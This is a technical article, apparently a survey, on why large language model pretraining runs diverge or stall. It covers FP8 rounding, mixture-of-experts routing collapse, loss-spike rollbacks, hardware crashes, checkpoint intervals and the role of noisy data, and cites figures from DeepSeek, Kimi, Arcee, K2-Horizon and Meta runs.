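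They traced much of the problem to the adjustable scale weights in the normalisation layers, which tend to cluster just below 1. The most common version of the 8-bit format can store numbers only up to 448. When the largest value in a block lies between 0.5 and 1, the usual rule multiplies the whole block by 512 before storing it. Two weights of 0.884 and 0.904 become about 453 and 463. Both exceed the limit, so the software stores them as 448, and they come back as 0.875. If this happens to all 32 weights in a block, the differences between them are lost. The resulting errors do not average out, so they bias the gradient.

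*End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes choosing a larger scale so that nothing overflows. Su and colleagues tried raising the scale by one power of two, but this did not prevent the divergence. The example suggests why. Multiplied by 256 instead of 512, the two weights become about 226 and 231. The format has no values between 224 and 240, so both weights round to 224 and come back as 0.875.

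Two other changes did work in language models: keeping activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, in bfloat16, and using the 8-bit format to compute the model's predictions but not its gradients. The timing of a change in precision also matters. In a small test network that normally diverged at about step 5,090, switching to 32-bit numbers at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Engineers who wait for the loss to rise may therefore have to go back well before the spike to save a run.

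Su and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for much larger models, and the evidence from larger runs is mixed. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, trained stably in FP8 for 900 billion tokens, with a loss within 0.25% of a bfloat16 run. *Apertus* (2025) describes a less successful switch to FP8 in a model of only 8 billion parameters. The team made the switch after about 8 trillion tokens, and training stayed stable for another 300 billion before the loss rose and they rolled back.

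Apertus failed even though it was the smaller model, so size alone can't explain the difference. The Ling team gave each small block of numbers its own scale and normalised the queries and keys, while the Apertus team used one scale for a whole matrix. Either feature might have protected Ling-1T, but neither report separates their effects. A trial of 200 billion tokens would have found nothing wrong with the Apertus run, so trials may need to be longer than that.

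### Routing among experts

MoE models can suffer expert collapse, a failure that other models can't have. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which can make the router send it still more tokens. Other experts then receive too few to learn anything useful, which wastes much of the model.

Arcee AI ran into it with Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the first few runs started well, with a falling loss and a roughly even load across experts. Later the load became uneven, and the loss levelled off. The team tracked this with a measure called MaxVio:

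MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load

If the busiest expert receives seven times the average load, MaxVio is 6. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then climbed suddenly.

The team lowered the learning rate and made two changes to the normalisation layers. Each helped for a time, but the collapse came back. With little time left, the team made six changes at once. They replaced the method for balancing the experts, added a small penalty for uneven loads, switched from MXFP8 back to bfloat16, added z-loss, increased the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model from three to six, and prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same batch. The collapse stopped, but nobody knows which change was responsible.

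A standard setting can transfer poorly. The engineers had planned to use z-loss at its usual weight of 0.0001, but a bug had set the weight to zero. When they introduced z-loss partway through training, larger weights destabilised the model, so they settled for 0.000001.

Arcee had also built two smaller models, partly to check its plans before scaling up. Each used 8 of its 128 experts for each token, or about 6%. Trinity Large used 4 of 256, or about 1.6%, so Arcee could not learn from the smaller models how routing would behave when it was four times as sparse. Arcee also trained Trinity Large with the Muon optimizer, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) links to uneven routing.

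The penalty that is meant to keep experts balanced can itself go wrong. For N experts with one choice per token, the usual version is

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With a perfectly even load and equal probabilities, the penalty is 1. Now take two experts, A and B. For 60% of tokens, the router gives A a probability of 51%, and for the other 40% it gives B a probability of 100%. A receives 60% of the tokens, but its average probability is only about 31%. The penalty is 2 × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694), or about 0.92. The load is less even, yet the penalty has gone down.

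*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a collapse of this kind in a model with 64 experts. The load became less even in all 47 MoE layers, and the penalty tended to fall as the imbalance grew. The penalty fell by more than the prediction loss rose, so the total loss kept improving even as predictions got worse. To test the penalty's role, the team started a second run from a checkpoint saved before the failure, with the penalty weight lowered to 0.005. The comparison suggests that too strong a penalty caused the collapse. Engineers might first respond to uneven routing by strengthening the penalty, which could make this problem worse.

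Routing can also become unstable after pretraining. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in whether training could change the router. When the router could change, the share of experts in one layer that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. The developers then restored the old router without changing any other parameters. The load evened out again and benchmark scores did not change, which is strong evidence that the router, not the experts, caused the imbalance. They froze the router for the rest of their reinforcement learning.

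### DeepSeek's two generations

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, offers the closest thing to a test of whether a developer that trains one model stably can do the same with the next. When it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks during all of pretraining. Its methods already had limits, however, and Su and colleagues note that DeepSeek attributed certain training failures to a way of storing gradients in 8-bit blocks.

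DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters and used 8 of 256 experts for each token. The larger of its two successors described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 6 of 384 experts, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also introduced a new attention design and trained most of the parameters with the Muon optimizer.

Several known dangers were covered in advance. The new attention design allowed DeepSeek to normalise the queries and keys, so it had no need for QK-Clip. For the parameters still trained with AdamW, it set β₂ to 0.95 and ε to 10⁻²⁰, far below the usual 10⁻⁸. It also refined the arithmetic in Muon. The software makes the strengths of an update equal by applying a formula to them repeatedly, and DeepSeek ended with two rounds of

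x ← 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

which turns a strength of 0.8 into 0.996 in a single round.

DeepSeek's training loss spiked anyway. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint restored the model for a while, but the spikes returned. DeepSeek found that they always came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. DeepSeek used two remedies.

The first, Anticipatory Routing, processes text with the model's current parameters but chooses experts using the parameters from some steps earlier. A sudden change in the model therefore can't alter the routing straight away, which may be why the method breaks the cycle. Training is about 20% slower with Anticipatory Routing on, so DeepSeek's software uses it only when a spike occurs. The software rolls training back a short way, uses the method for a period, and then returns to normal training.

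The second remedy limits the extreme values directly. Inside each expert, the model multiplies two sets of numbers. DeepSeek kept one set between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so their product can't grow without limit.

Both models completed their training, and DeepSeek reports that neither remedy made them worse. But DeepSeek also says it does not fully understand why the remedies work, so it is hard to predict whether they will still be enough for a larger or sparser model.

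### Do small trials predict large runs?

An optimistic reading of this history is that instability has become an ordinary engineering problem that developers can solve in advance with small trials, good monitoring and a growing set of standard remedies. A less optimistic reading is that they have solved it only for the settings they have already tried.

Kimi K2 is the optimists' best example. A trial with about a twentieth of the parameters revealed the problem, the team designed a remedy, and the full run was smooth. Wortsman and colleagues had likewise used small models to predict correctly that a larger one would diverge. In both cases the researchers knew to measure attention logits, whose growth is visible long before the loss changes, even in small models.

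Trials are much less informative when a failure depends on something they leave out, such as the sparse routing missing from Arcee's small models. The length of a run is harder to reproduce, because a trial on the full number of tokens uses much of the computation it is meant to save. The late failures that Chen and colleagues produced appeared only after long, apparently healthy training. The learning-rate schedule may matter for the same reason. Su and colleagues found that gradually lowering the rate suppressed instabilities late in training in their small test network, whereas DeepSeek held V4's rate at its peak for most of the run.

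The largest published runs do not show instability rising steadily with size:

| Model | Parameters | Experts used per token | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 4 of 256 (1.6%) | Experts collapsed in the first few runs |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | No irrecoverable spikes or rollbacks |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 8 of 384 (2.1%) | Logits reached the limit, but no spikes |
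| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 6 of 384 (1.6%) | Spikes returned after rollbacks |

The two models with the most serious trouble also had the sparsest routing. This fits the idea that new settings matter more than size, but four models are too few to establish it, and they differ in many other ways. DeepSeek also does not say how much of the trouble occurred in V4-Pro and how much in its smaller counterpart, which used 6 of 256 experts.

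*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of 896 experts, or about 1.8%. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) called routing and optimization "first-order challenges" at that level of sparsity. Instead of simply reusing the training methods that had given Kimi K2 a smooth run, the company replaced its method for balancing experts and changed Muon to treat each attention head separately. It says these changes made training stable.

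On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better. DeepSeek had already completed a training run without instability and had guarded against several known failures, yet it still encountered one it could not explain. But the optimists are right that such failures no longer have to end a project, since Arcee and DeepSeek both found remedies and finished their models.

The published record probably makes training look smoother than it is, because developers have good reason to advertise a clean run and may publish nothing about a model they abandon. Teams that invent a remedy partly offset this bias, because they have to describe the problem it solves.

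Claims of stability can also cover less than they seem to. DeepSeek said that V3 had no irrecoverable spikes, which leaves open whether it had recoverable ones. Arcee wrote in its report's abstract that its models finished training with zero loss spikes, but described the collapsed runs only in the discussion near the end. Unsmoothed loss curves are better evidence. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows a single isolated spike, although it omits the first steps, as Kimi K2's does. Even a complete curve of the final run leaves out training that engineers discarded. In the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, a large share of the instability occurred in these discarded stretches.

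## How much time do spikes and failures cost a training run?

After a loss spike or a crash, a run loses the steps since its last good checkpoint, and thousands of chips do nothing useful while the software restarts. *K2-Horizon* is the best public record of spikes, because the K2 Team counted spikes in the training it discarded as well as in the training that produced the finished model.

### Rollbacks in the largest K2-Horizon model

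To count spikes, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step with its recent history:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over the latest 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A spike episode starts when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. The jump had a z of about 15, so a typical fluctuation was about 0.012.

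During the run, the team used a simpler monitor. Every 30 minutes, it checked the last 35 minutes of losses and returned the run to a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. Fixed limits work only while the normal loss stays below them. In the second phase of training, which used different data, the loss averaged between 0.98 and 1.10, so a limit of 0.97 would have flagged ordinary steps.

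The team could react to spikes but not predict them. It checked the size of the gradient for warning signs and found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and those steps may already be part of the spike.

The K2 Team distinguishes restarts, which go back to the latest checkpoint and discard at most 250 steps, from rollbacks, which go back further. It rolled the model back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike episode. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, just under 1% of the run. In phase 1, 184 of the 267 spike episodes (69%) occurred on stretches that the team later discarded, compared with 38 of 109 (35%) in phase 2. These shares partly reflect repetition, because a spike that recurred when the team replayed the same steps counted as a new episode.

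The worst repeated spike came late in phase 1, near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next four steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training got past the point where the loss had spiked. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also got past it, so the original checkpoint at that step probably already contained the fault.

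More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 Team deliberately let the monitor repeat such loops without limit, so that repeated failures at one step would show engineers which checkpoint to distrust. Each attempt discarded only about 20 steps but needed a restart. At ten minutes per restart, forty would take nearly seven hours.

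*K2-Horizon* does not give the total number of discarded steps, but its other figures put it between about 4% and 36% of the 450,000 steps in the finished run. The upper limit assumes that every rollback was as deep as the deepest one in its phase, which gives 29 × 4,217 + 11 × 3,761 = 163,664 steps. The true figure is probably far lower, since few rollbacks are likely to have matched the deepest. The lower limit counts the deepest rollback in each phase once and the other 38 at 250 steps each, because every rollback went back more than 250 steps. Neither limit includes restarts.

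### Steadier models in the same family

Most of the smaller K2-Horizon models had far less trouble:

| Parameters | Steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) | Spike episodes on discarded stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 | 3% |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 | 21% |
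| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 | 5% |
| 36 billion (MoE) | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 | 9% |
| 375 billion (MoE), phase 1 | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 | 69% |
| 375 billion (MoE), phase 2 | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 | 35% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is an outlier. Its longest rollback alone discarded 2% of its run, and it needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter model. Both models were trained on the same batches of text in the same order, so neither size nor data alone can explain the difference.

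The timing of the spikes also matters for a schedule. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell steadily, 91% of the episodes came in the first 40% of training. In the others, which kept the learning rate at its peak, the share was between 43% and 67%. The family's predecessor, a 70-billion-parameter model described in *K2-V2* (2025), also had a falling learning rate, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate explains why more of the spikes came later in the other models. If so, a developer that holds the rate at its peak cannot assume that a run with few spikes in its early weeks will stay that way.

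Some of the discarded work may have been unnecessary. Half of the largest model's phase-1 spike episodes lasted four steps or fewer, and the training kept in the finished model includes 154 episodes across both phases. The K2-V2 team returned to an earlier checkpoint only when a spike was wide, because wide spikes sometimes left the model worse at practical tasks.

Mid-training was more stable. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 57,000 steps in this phase, mostly at a much lower learning rate, with 30 restarts and only three rollbacks. The longest rollback discarded 1,249 steps.

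### Crashes

The chips in a large run exchange gradients at every step, so one broken chip normally stops all of them. Meta's engineers kept a public logbook of these failures while training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on about 1,000 chips. In two months they restarted the run by hand 35 times and swapped out more than 100 machines, according to slides from a talk at sam.onl (2026). According to the same slides, Meta's later Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters ran on 16,000 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. By then, software handled 99% of the recoveries.

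According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection pretrained Beam, an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 chips in 21.9 days. It spent 77% of that time, or 16.9 days, on training steps that remained in the finished model's history, a share that engineers call goodput. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the remaining 5.0 days, so interruptions took about 3.3 days.

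The run had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but the chips then ran slowly and typically needed 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. Goodput does not count the slowdown as lost time. The chips averaged 18% of their theoretical peak speed over the whole run, compared with 21% when running steadily, so slow running probably added about another two days.

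Typical interruptions account for only part of the 3.3 days. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes at the run's average speed, so a crash would lose about six minutes of work on average. With the 9.7 minutes of downtime, each interruption would take about 16 minutes, and all 103 would take about 28 hours. Much of the rest probably came from a few long stoppages. Reflection reports several power failures that made all its chips unusable.

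For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with all the fixes it had collected, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Better hardware checks, alarm settings and checkpoint timing all contributed. But that stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so a rare, long outage was less likely to occur during it.

A few bad machines can cause many of a cluster's problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a cluster of 63 machines with 504 chips in total, where three machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from training. The cluster also had a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 machines ran together, so tests on two to four machines had not revealed it.

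### How often to save

Engineers can limit the work a crash destroys by saving checkpoints more often, but each save also takes time. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long a training run will take, divides the lost time into start-up, recovery from faults and saving. Only the last two depend on how often engineers save.

Let s be the time that training stops for each save, M the average time between failures, and T the training time between saves. Saving takes up a fraction s/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work. Since there is one failure in every period M, this costs a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is

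s/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and the total is smallest when the two are equal. This gives

T = √(2sM)

Llama 3's interruptions came 186 minutes apart on average. If saving a checkpoint stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work would then each take about 5% of the time. Saving every five minutes would raise the total loss from 10% to 21%, and saving once an hour would raise it to 18%. These figures exclude restart time, which is about the same whatever the interval.

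Shortening the pause for each checkpoint saves more time than choosing a better interval between checkpoints. Beam's software copied each checkpoint in the background while training continued. If that cut the pause from one minute to one second, the best interval for Llama 3's failure rate would be 2.5 minutes, and the share of time lost would fall to 1.3%. In practice, the storage system limits how often a run can save checkpoints, since a full Beam checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes.

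### Larger clusters

More chips mean more failures, but these need not take up much of a run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta training job on 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. Hardware caused 78% of the job's interruptions.

A run on 100,000 chips would have an estimated one failure every 18 minutes. Restarts also take longer with more chips because the chips have to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. This delays the whole restart because the chips can load their share of the checkpoint only after the network is working again (*FFTrainer*, 2025). A full restart took up to 10 minutes in Meta's tests, which would leave as few as 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%.

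Even that figure is too optimistic, because it leaves out repeated work. With a failure every 18 minutes and a one-minute save, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 18), or six minutes. Saving and repeated work would then take up a third of the time, not counting restarts.

Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. The restarted group then copies the current model from them and rejoins. The method shortened the stoppage from 10 minutes to 3 and would raise effective training time to 80%. It did no significant harm to the model in their tests, but those tests used only 256 chips.

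Some hardware faults do not stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corruption and similar numerical faults to seven machines, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) likewise reports that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a failed run takes from several hours to several days. A fault that someone has to track down can therefore delay a run as long as dozens of automatic restarts.

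### From percentages to days

The table applies these shares to a run that would take 90 days without interruption. The developers do not all measure useful time in exactly the same way, so small differences mean little.

| Case | Useful share of time | Days added to a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 chips | 95–97% | 3–5 |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 92% | 8 |
| Beam, whole run without other uses of the cluster | 83% | 18 |
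| Meta, 100,000 chips, restarting one group | 80% | 22 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips, restarting everything | 44% | 115 |

On the same scale, the rollbacks in the largest K2-Horizon model would add between 3.5 and 33 days, not counting the restarts.

A developer that knows its cluster can include the usual losses in its schedule, so only losses beyond those can cause delay. If it planned for Beam's 92% and achieved 83%, pretraining would finish about ten days late, though slack in the schedule might absorb some of that. Routine crashes are therefore more likely to make a developer miss its target date on a new or much larger cluster, where it has no record to plan from.

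### Trouble that nobody notices

Visible spikes waste fairly little time because engineers usually catch them within minutes or hours. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more time it wastes. LLM360, the open-source project behind the K2 models, recorded two major spikes in an earlier model with 65 billion parameters. The first lasted about 34 checkpoints before the team went back to checkpoint 160. The second began at checkpoint 186 of the rerun and lasted about eight checkpoints.

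The main stage of that run had 360 checkpoints, so the first spike alone used up the equivalent of about 9% of that stage's training. Slow detection was part of the reason, but Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM360 K2* that the team also deliberately let training continue for some steps after each spike so that researchers could study what happened.

A slow drift, like the one behind the late failures that Chen and colleagues produced, would cause a longer delay. Suppose that in a 90-day run the drift begins on day 60 but the loss does not rise until day 80. The engineers would have to go back to day 60 and lose 20 days, as much time as 480 one-hour restarts. They would also have to find the cause before restarting, or the repeated run might fail in the same way.

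The formula for the best checkpoint interval assumes that engineers notice a failure at once and need only the latest checkpoint. If they notice it late, they may no longer have a checkpoint from just before the fault. To save storage, the K2 Team deletes most of its older checkpoints and usually keeps one for every 5,000 steps, so returning to an older checkpoint can discard thousands more steps than the fault requires.

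Regular tests of the model's abilities can reveal damage that the loss does not show, but they also raise false alarms. During mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model suddenly lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with no spike in the loss. By the next test it had recovered and was scoring higher than before, so rolling back at the first bad score would have discarded useful training.

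## Can bad data make training diverge?

In 2022, Google's PaLM team tested whether the training text caused the loss spikes in its 540-billion-parameter model. According to Molybog and colleagues, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the 200 to 500 batches around the spike, which then did not return. The team later trained the model on the skipped batches, and they caused no spike.

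This suggests that the spikes came from a combination of data and model state. Batches that were harmful in themselves should have caused a spike the second time too, and skipping them should not have helped if the checkpoint would have failed on any text. For example, a batch might produce large gradients for parameters whose average v happens to be small at that moment, but be harmless a few hundred steps later.

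The test does not show that the skipped batches were unusual, because any change in the order of the text might have prevented the spike. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a chapter of an engineering handbook, reports that the PaLM team never found the root cause.

Later evidence also suggests that single documents are rarely the whole cause. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, trained a transformer twice on the same text in the same order, but with different starting values. The loss's ordinary ups and downs matched in the two runs, but the spikes came at different steps. A document that harmed every model would have caused a spike at the same step in both.

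The order of the text may still matter. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in *K2-Horizon* trained on the text in one order and needed 56 rollbacks between them. The 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models trained on the same text in another order and needed only six. But the models also differ in size and design, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Random tokens in clean text

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) at Meta provide the most direct evidence that bad data can make training diverge. They added random tokens to clean text from the data behind Llama 4. They drew these noise tokens from a fixed list, each with equal probability, and either inserted them between clean tokens or replaced clean tokens with them. The noise ratio is the share of noise in the final text, so at 55%, 1,000 clean tokens receive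 about 1,222 inserted ones. Some lists were very short because real noise often uses few symbols. A hash code, for instance, contains only digits and a few letters.

The experiments used models with about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, trained for up to 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, with 20 random seeds per setting. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps, so brief spikes did not count. On clean text, none of the 20 runs at each size diverged.

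| What they varied | Range | Effect on the share of runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio, in a model with 540 million parameters | 30% to 70% | Rose from 0% to 100% |
| Number of different noise tokens | 5 to 200,000 | Higher with fewer different tokens |
| How common the noise tokens are in clean text | Absent to about 12 million uses each | Almost none |
| Placement of the noise | Inserted or written over clean tokens | Higher when inserted |
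| Depth, at a fixed width | 5 to 35 layers | Large increase |
| Width, at a fixed depth | 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per token | Little change |
| Type of model | Ordinary or mixture-of-experts | About the same |

Whether a run diverged also depended heavily on chance. In one set of four runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 15% noise, which differed only in their random seed, two diverged.

The result for depth is the most relevant one to very large models. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise. The largest models have more layers, such as 61 in Kimi K2 and 108 in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model. They might tolerate even less noise, but nobody has tested this at their size.

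Ru and colleagues concluded in 2025 that random noise slightly raises the loss but causes no spikes or divergence. Zhang and colleagues later found that noise is least likely to cause divergence when it is spread over many different tokens. This explains the disagreement, because Ru and colleagues drew their noise from the whole vocabulary.

### Noise or a high learning rate?

Noisy data made the query and key vectors in the models' attention layers grow longer, which raised the attention logits until training failed. The logits also rise when the learning rate is too high, but with noisy data, training failed at lower logits.

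Zhang and colleagues compared the noisy runs with runs on clean text at learning rates between 0.0325 and 0.0525, chosen so that similar shares would diverge. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, about when the first failures began. In the clean runs at high learning rates, all those that diverged had logits above about 4,000. With noisy data, divergence began to appear in settings where the logits passed about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000, even when all 20 runs failed. The same thresholds held for the other model sizes they checked. Parameter magnitudes also grew with the learning rate but not with the amount of noise.

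By this test, a failing run whose largest logit is 2,500 probably has a data problem, while a largest logit of 5,000 would suggest a problem with the learning rate. The thresholds depend on when engineers measure the logits. Wortsman and colleagues' higher limit of about 10,000 was based on measurements at step 2,000.

The test does not work for models that limit their attention logits, as Kimi K2 and many other recent models do. When Zhang and colleagues added query-key normalisation, no run diverged, even with 70% noise. But even among runs that stayed stable, those trained on noisy text predicted clean text less well than those trained on clean text.

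The experiment shows that data can cause divergence, because the runs with and without noise had the same settings. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary web text does so. Most of the noise ratios were very high, and the noise was scattered through every document, whereas real junk often fills whole documents. The models also had little margin for error, because they had no query-key normalisation and their learning rate of 0.0185 was within a factor of three of rates at which clean runs diverged.

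### Repetition, single symbols and changes of source

In real training data, repeated text is the best-documented suspected cause of instability. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Olmo team examined batches at which an earlier model's loss or gradient had spiked, and found that many contained long runs of the same few tokens repeating. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or in one data order and not after reshuffling. Such sequences also appeared in batches that caused no spike. The PaLM team likewise found that whether a batch causes a spike depends on the model's state.

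When the Olmo team excluded these sequences from the loss, many but not all of the gradient spikes disappeared. The gradient's slow growth over the run, a separate warning sign, continued. In another test, which the team had designed to produce spikes quickly, changing the model's starting values cut the share of steps with extreme gradients from 0.40% to 0.03%, and the loss did not spike. A more stable model can therefore train on text that would cause spikes in a less stable one.

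The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model with 12 billion parameters, traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token filling the whole 8,192-token context. The developers then removed every sample with fewer than 82 different tokens. The diagnosis fits the finding that noise with few different tokens does the most harm, but tracing a spike to a batch is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

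Unusual text can move the loss without damaging the model, because each step's loss covers only that step's batch. Mellum2's training loss, for example, dipped at regular intervals, 16 times in each phase of training. The developers had sorted their samples by a hash, a code computed from the text, which placed exact duplicates side by side. They had also divided each phase into 16 similar parts, so the duplicates came up at about the same point in every part, or roughly every 11,500 steps in the first phase. The dips had no measurable effect on training.

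A sudden change of data source can move the loss in the same way. When the largest K2-Horizon model switched to a new data mix, its average loss rose from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch to 1.10 over the next 100. The new mix may have been harder to predict. But the K2 Team also discarded the optimizer's averages and warmed up the learning rate again, so neither the higher loss nor the lower rate of rollbacks afterwards can be attributed to the data alone.

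*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss spiked sharply whenever fine-tuning began on new data, and less when some of the old data stayed in the mix. After some steps, the loss fell below where it had started. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but the final loss lower, so it was better not to avoid the spike.

Sorting the data can also produce spikes. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered training examples by their influence on the model and reported substantial spikes, perhaps because each batch contained less variety. But models with larger spikes did not score significantly worse on benchmarks.

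Developers often change other settings along with the data, which makes it easy to blame the wrong change for instability. In *COPUS* (2026), the loss spiked when the batch size increased, because the learning rate rose with it before Adam's running average of squared gradients (v) had adjusted.

Finally, the overall make-up of a corpus might encourage spikes even if no single document causes them. Tian and Paquette studied a simple linear model in which the i-th component of the input has a typical size of i^(−α), so its variance is i^(−2α). If α is above 0.5, the total variance stays bounded as components are added. A few components then dominate, and their random fluctuations do not average out. The loss spiked when α was 0.9 and the learning rate was close to its limit, but with α = 0.3 it diverged at high rates without spiking first. If language models behave this way, removing odd documents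 would solve only part of the problem.

### Skipping, masking and filtering

Skipping batches causes little delay. Repeating 100 steps would take about five minutes at the average speed of Reflection's Beam run, plus the time for a restart. The skipped text can also be used later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a family of Chinese models called Ling, describes software that skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the data back into later batches at random. Its developers report steadier improvement as a result.

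But skipping data is often credited with recoveries it may not have caused. In Meta's 546-billion-parameter run, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without any skipping, so some of the spikes that engineers treat by skipping data would have subsided anyway. In Chen and colleagues' small models, skipping data only postponed the spikes.

Marin, an open research project, had a similar experience with a model of 32 billion parameters. Its software skipped steps that were more than two standard deviations from recent values. If the fluctuations were normally distributed, this rule would also discard about 2% of healthy steps. Even so, persistent spikes appeared after about 70,000 steps. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team also tried limiting the gradients and updates, rebuilding the optimizer's state and switching to other optimizers,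 but none of this helped. Marin then added query-key normalisation to the model. A wrong diagnosis can therefore waste far more time than the few minutes each skip takes.

Masking is more precise, because it leaves out individual tokens instead of whole batches. Chen and colleagues found that a few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the height of a fast spike. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average loss. Masking about 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes in a model with 162 million parameters, but the model learned less well. A high loss can also come from a rare word or an unusual fact that the model still needs to learn.

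Filtering the data before training avoids this problem because it selects text by its content. The Olmo team removed every document in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and masked any such sequences that remained. But filtering has to happen early. The Mellum2 developers left duplicates in their prepared data because removing them would have been difficult by the time the developers understood them.

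### When a spike comes back

Restarting from the same checkpoint repeats both the data and the model's state, so a spike that recurs at the same step does not prove that the data is bad. To separate their effects, engineers have to change one and keep the other the same.

| Test | If the spike returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, same batches | The cause is reproducible, but could be data, state or both | Suspect a hardware fault or small differences in arithmetic |
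| Same checkpoint, different batches | The model's state is probably at fault | The original batches, or their order, played a part |
| Different checkpoint, same batches | The batches are probably harmful | The model's state played a part |

In the PaLM test, changing either the batches or the checkpoint prevented the spike, which suggests that it depended on the combination of the two. The recurring spike in the largest K2-Horizon model went away when the team trained through the same steps from an earlier checkpoint, so cleaning the data would probably not have fixed it. If a spike recurs with the same batches from several checkpoints, engineers have good reason to read the documents in those batches. Spikes at regular intervals suggest a problem with how the data was arranged, as with Mellum2's duplicates.

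Before any of these tests, engineers can measure the loss on a fixed set of text that the model does not train on. If that loss has not changed, the batch was probably just unusual and training can continue.

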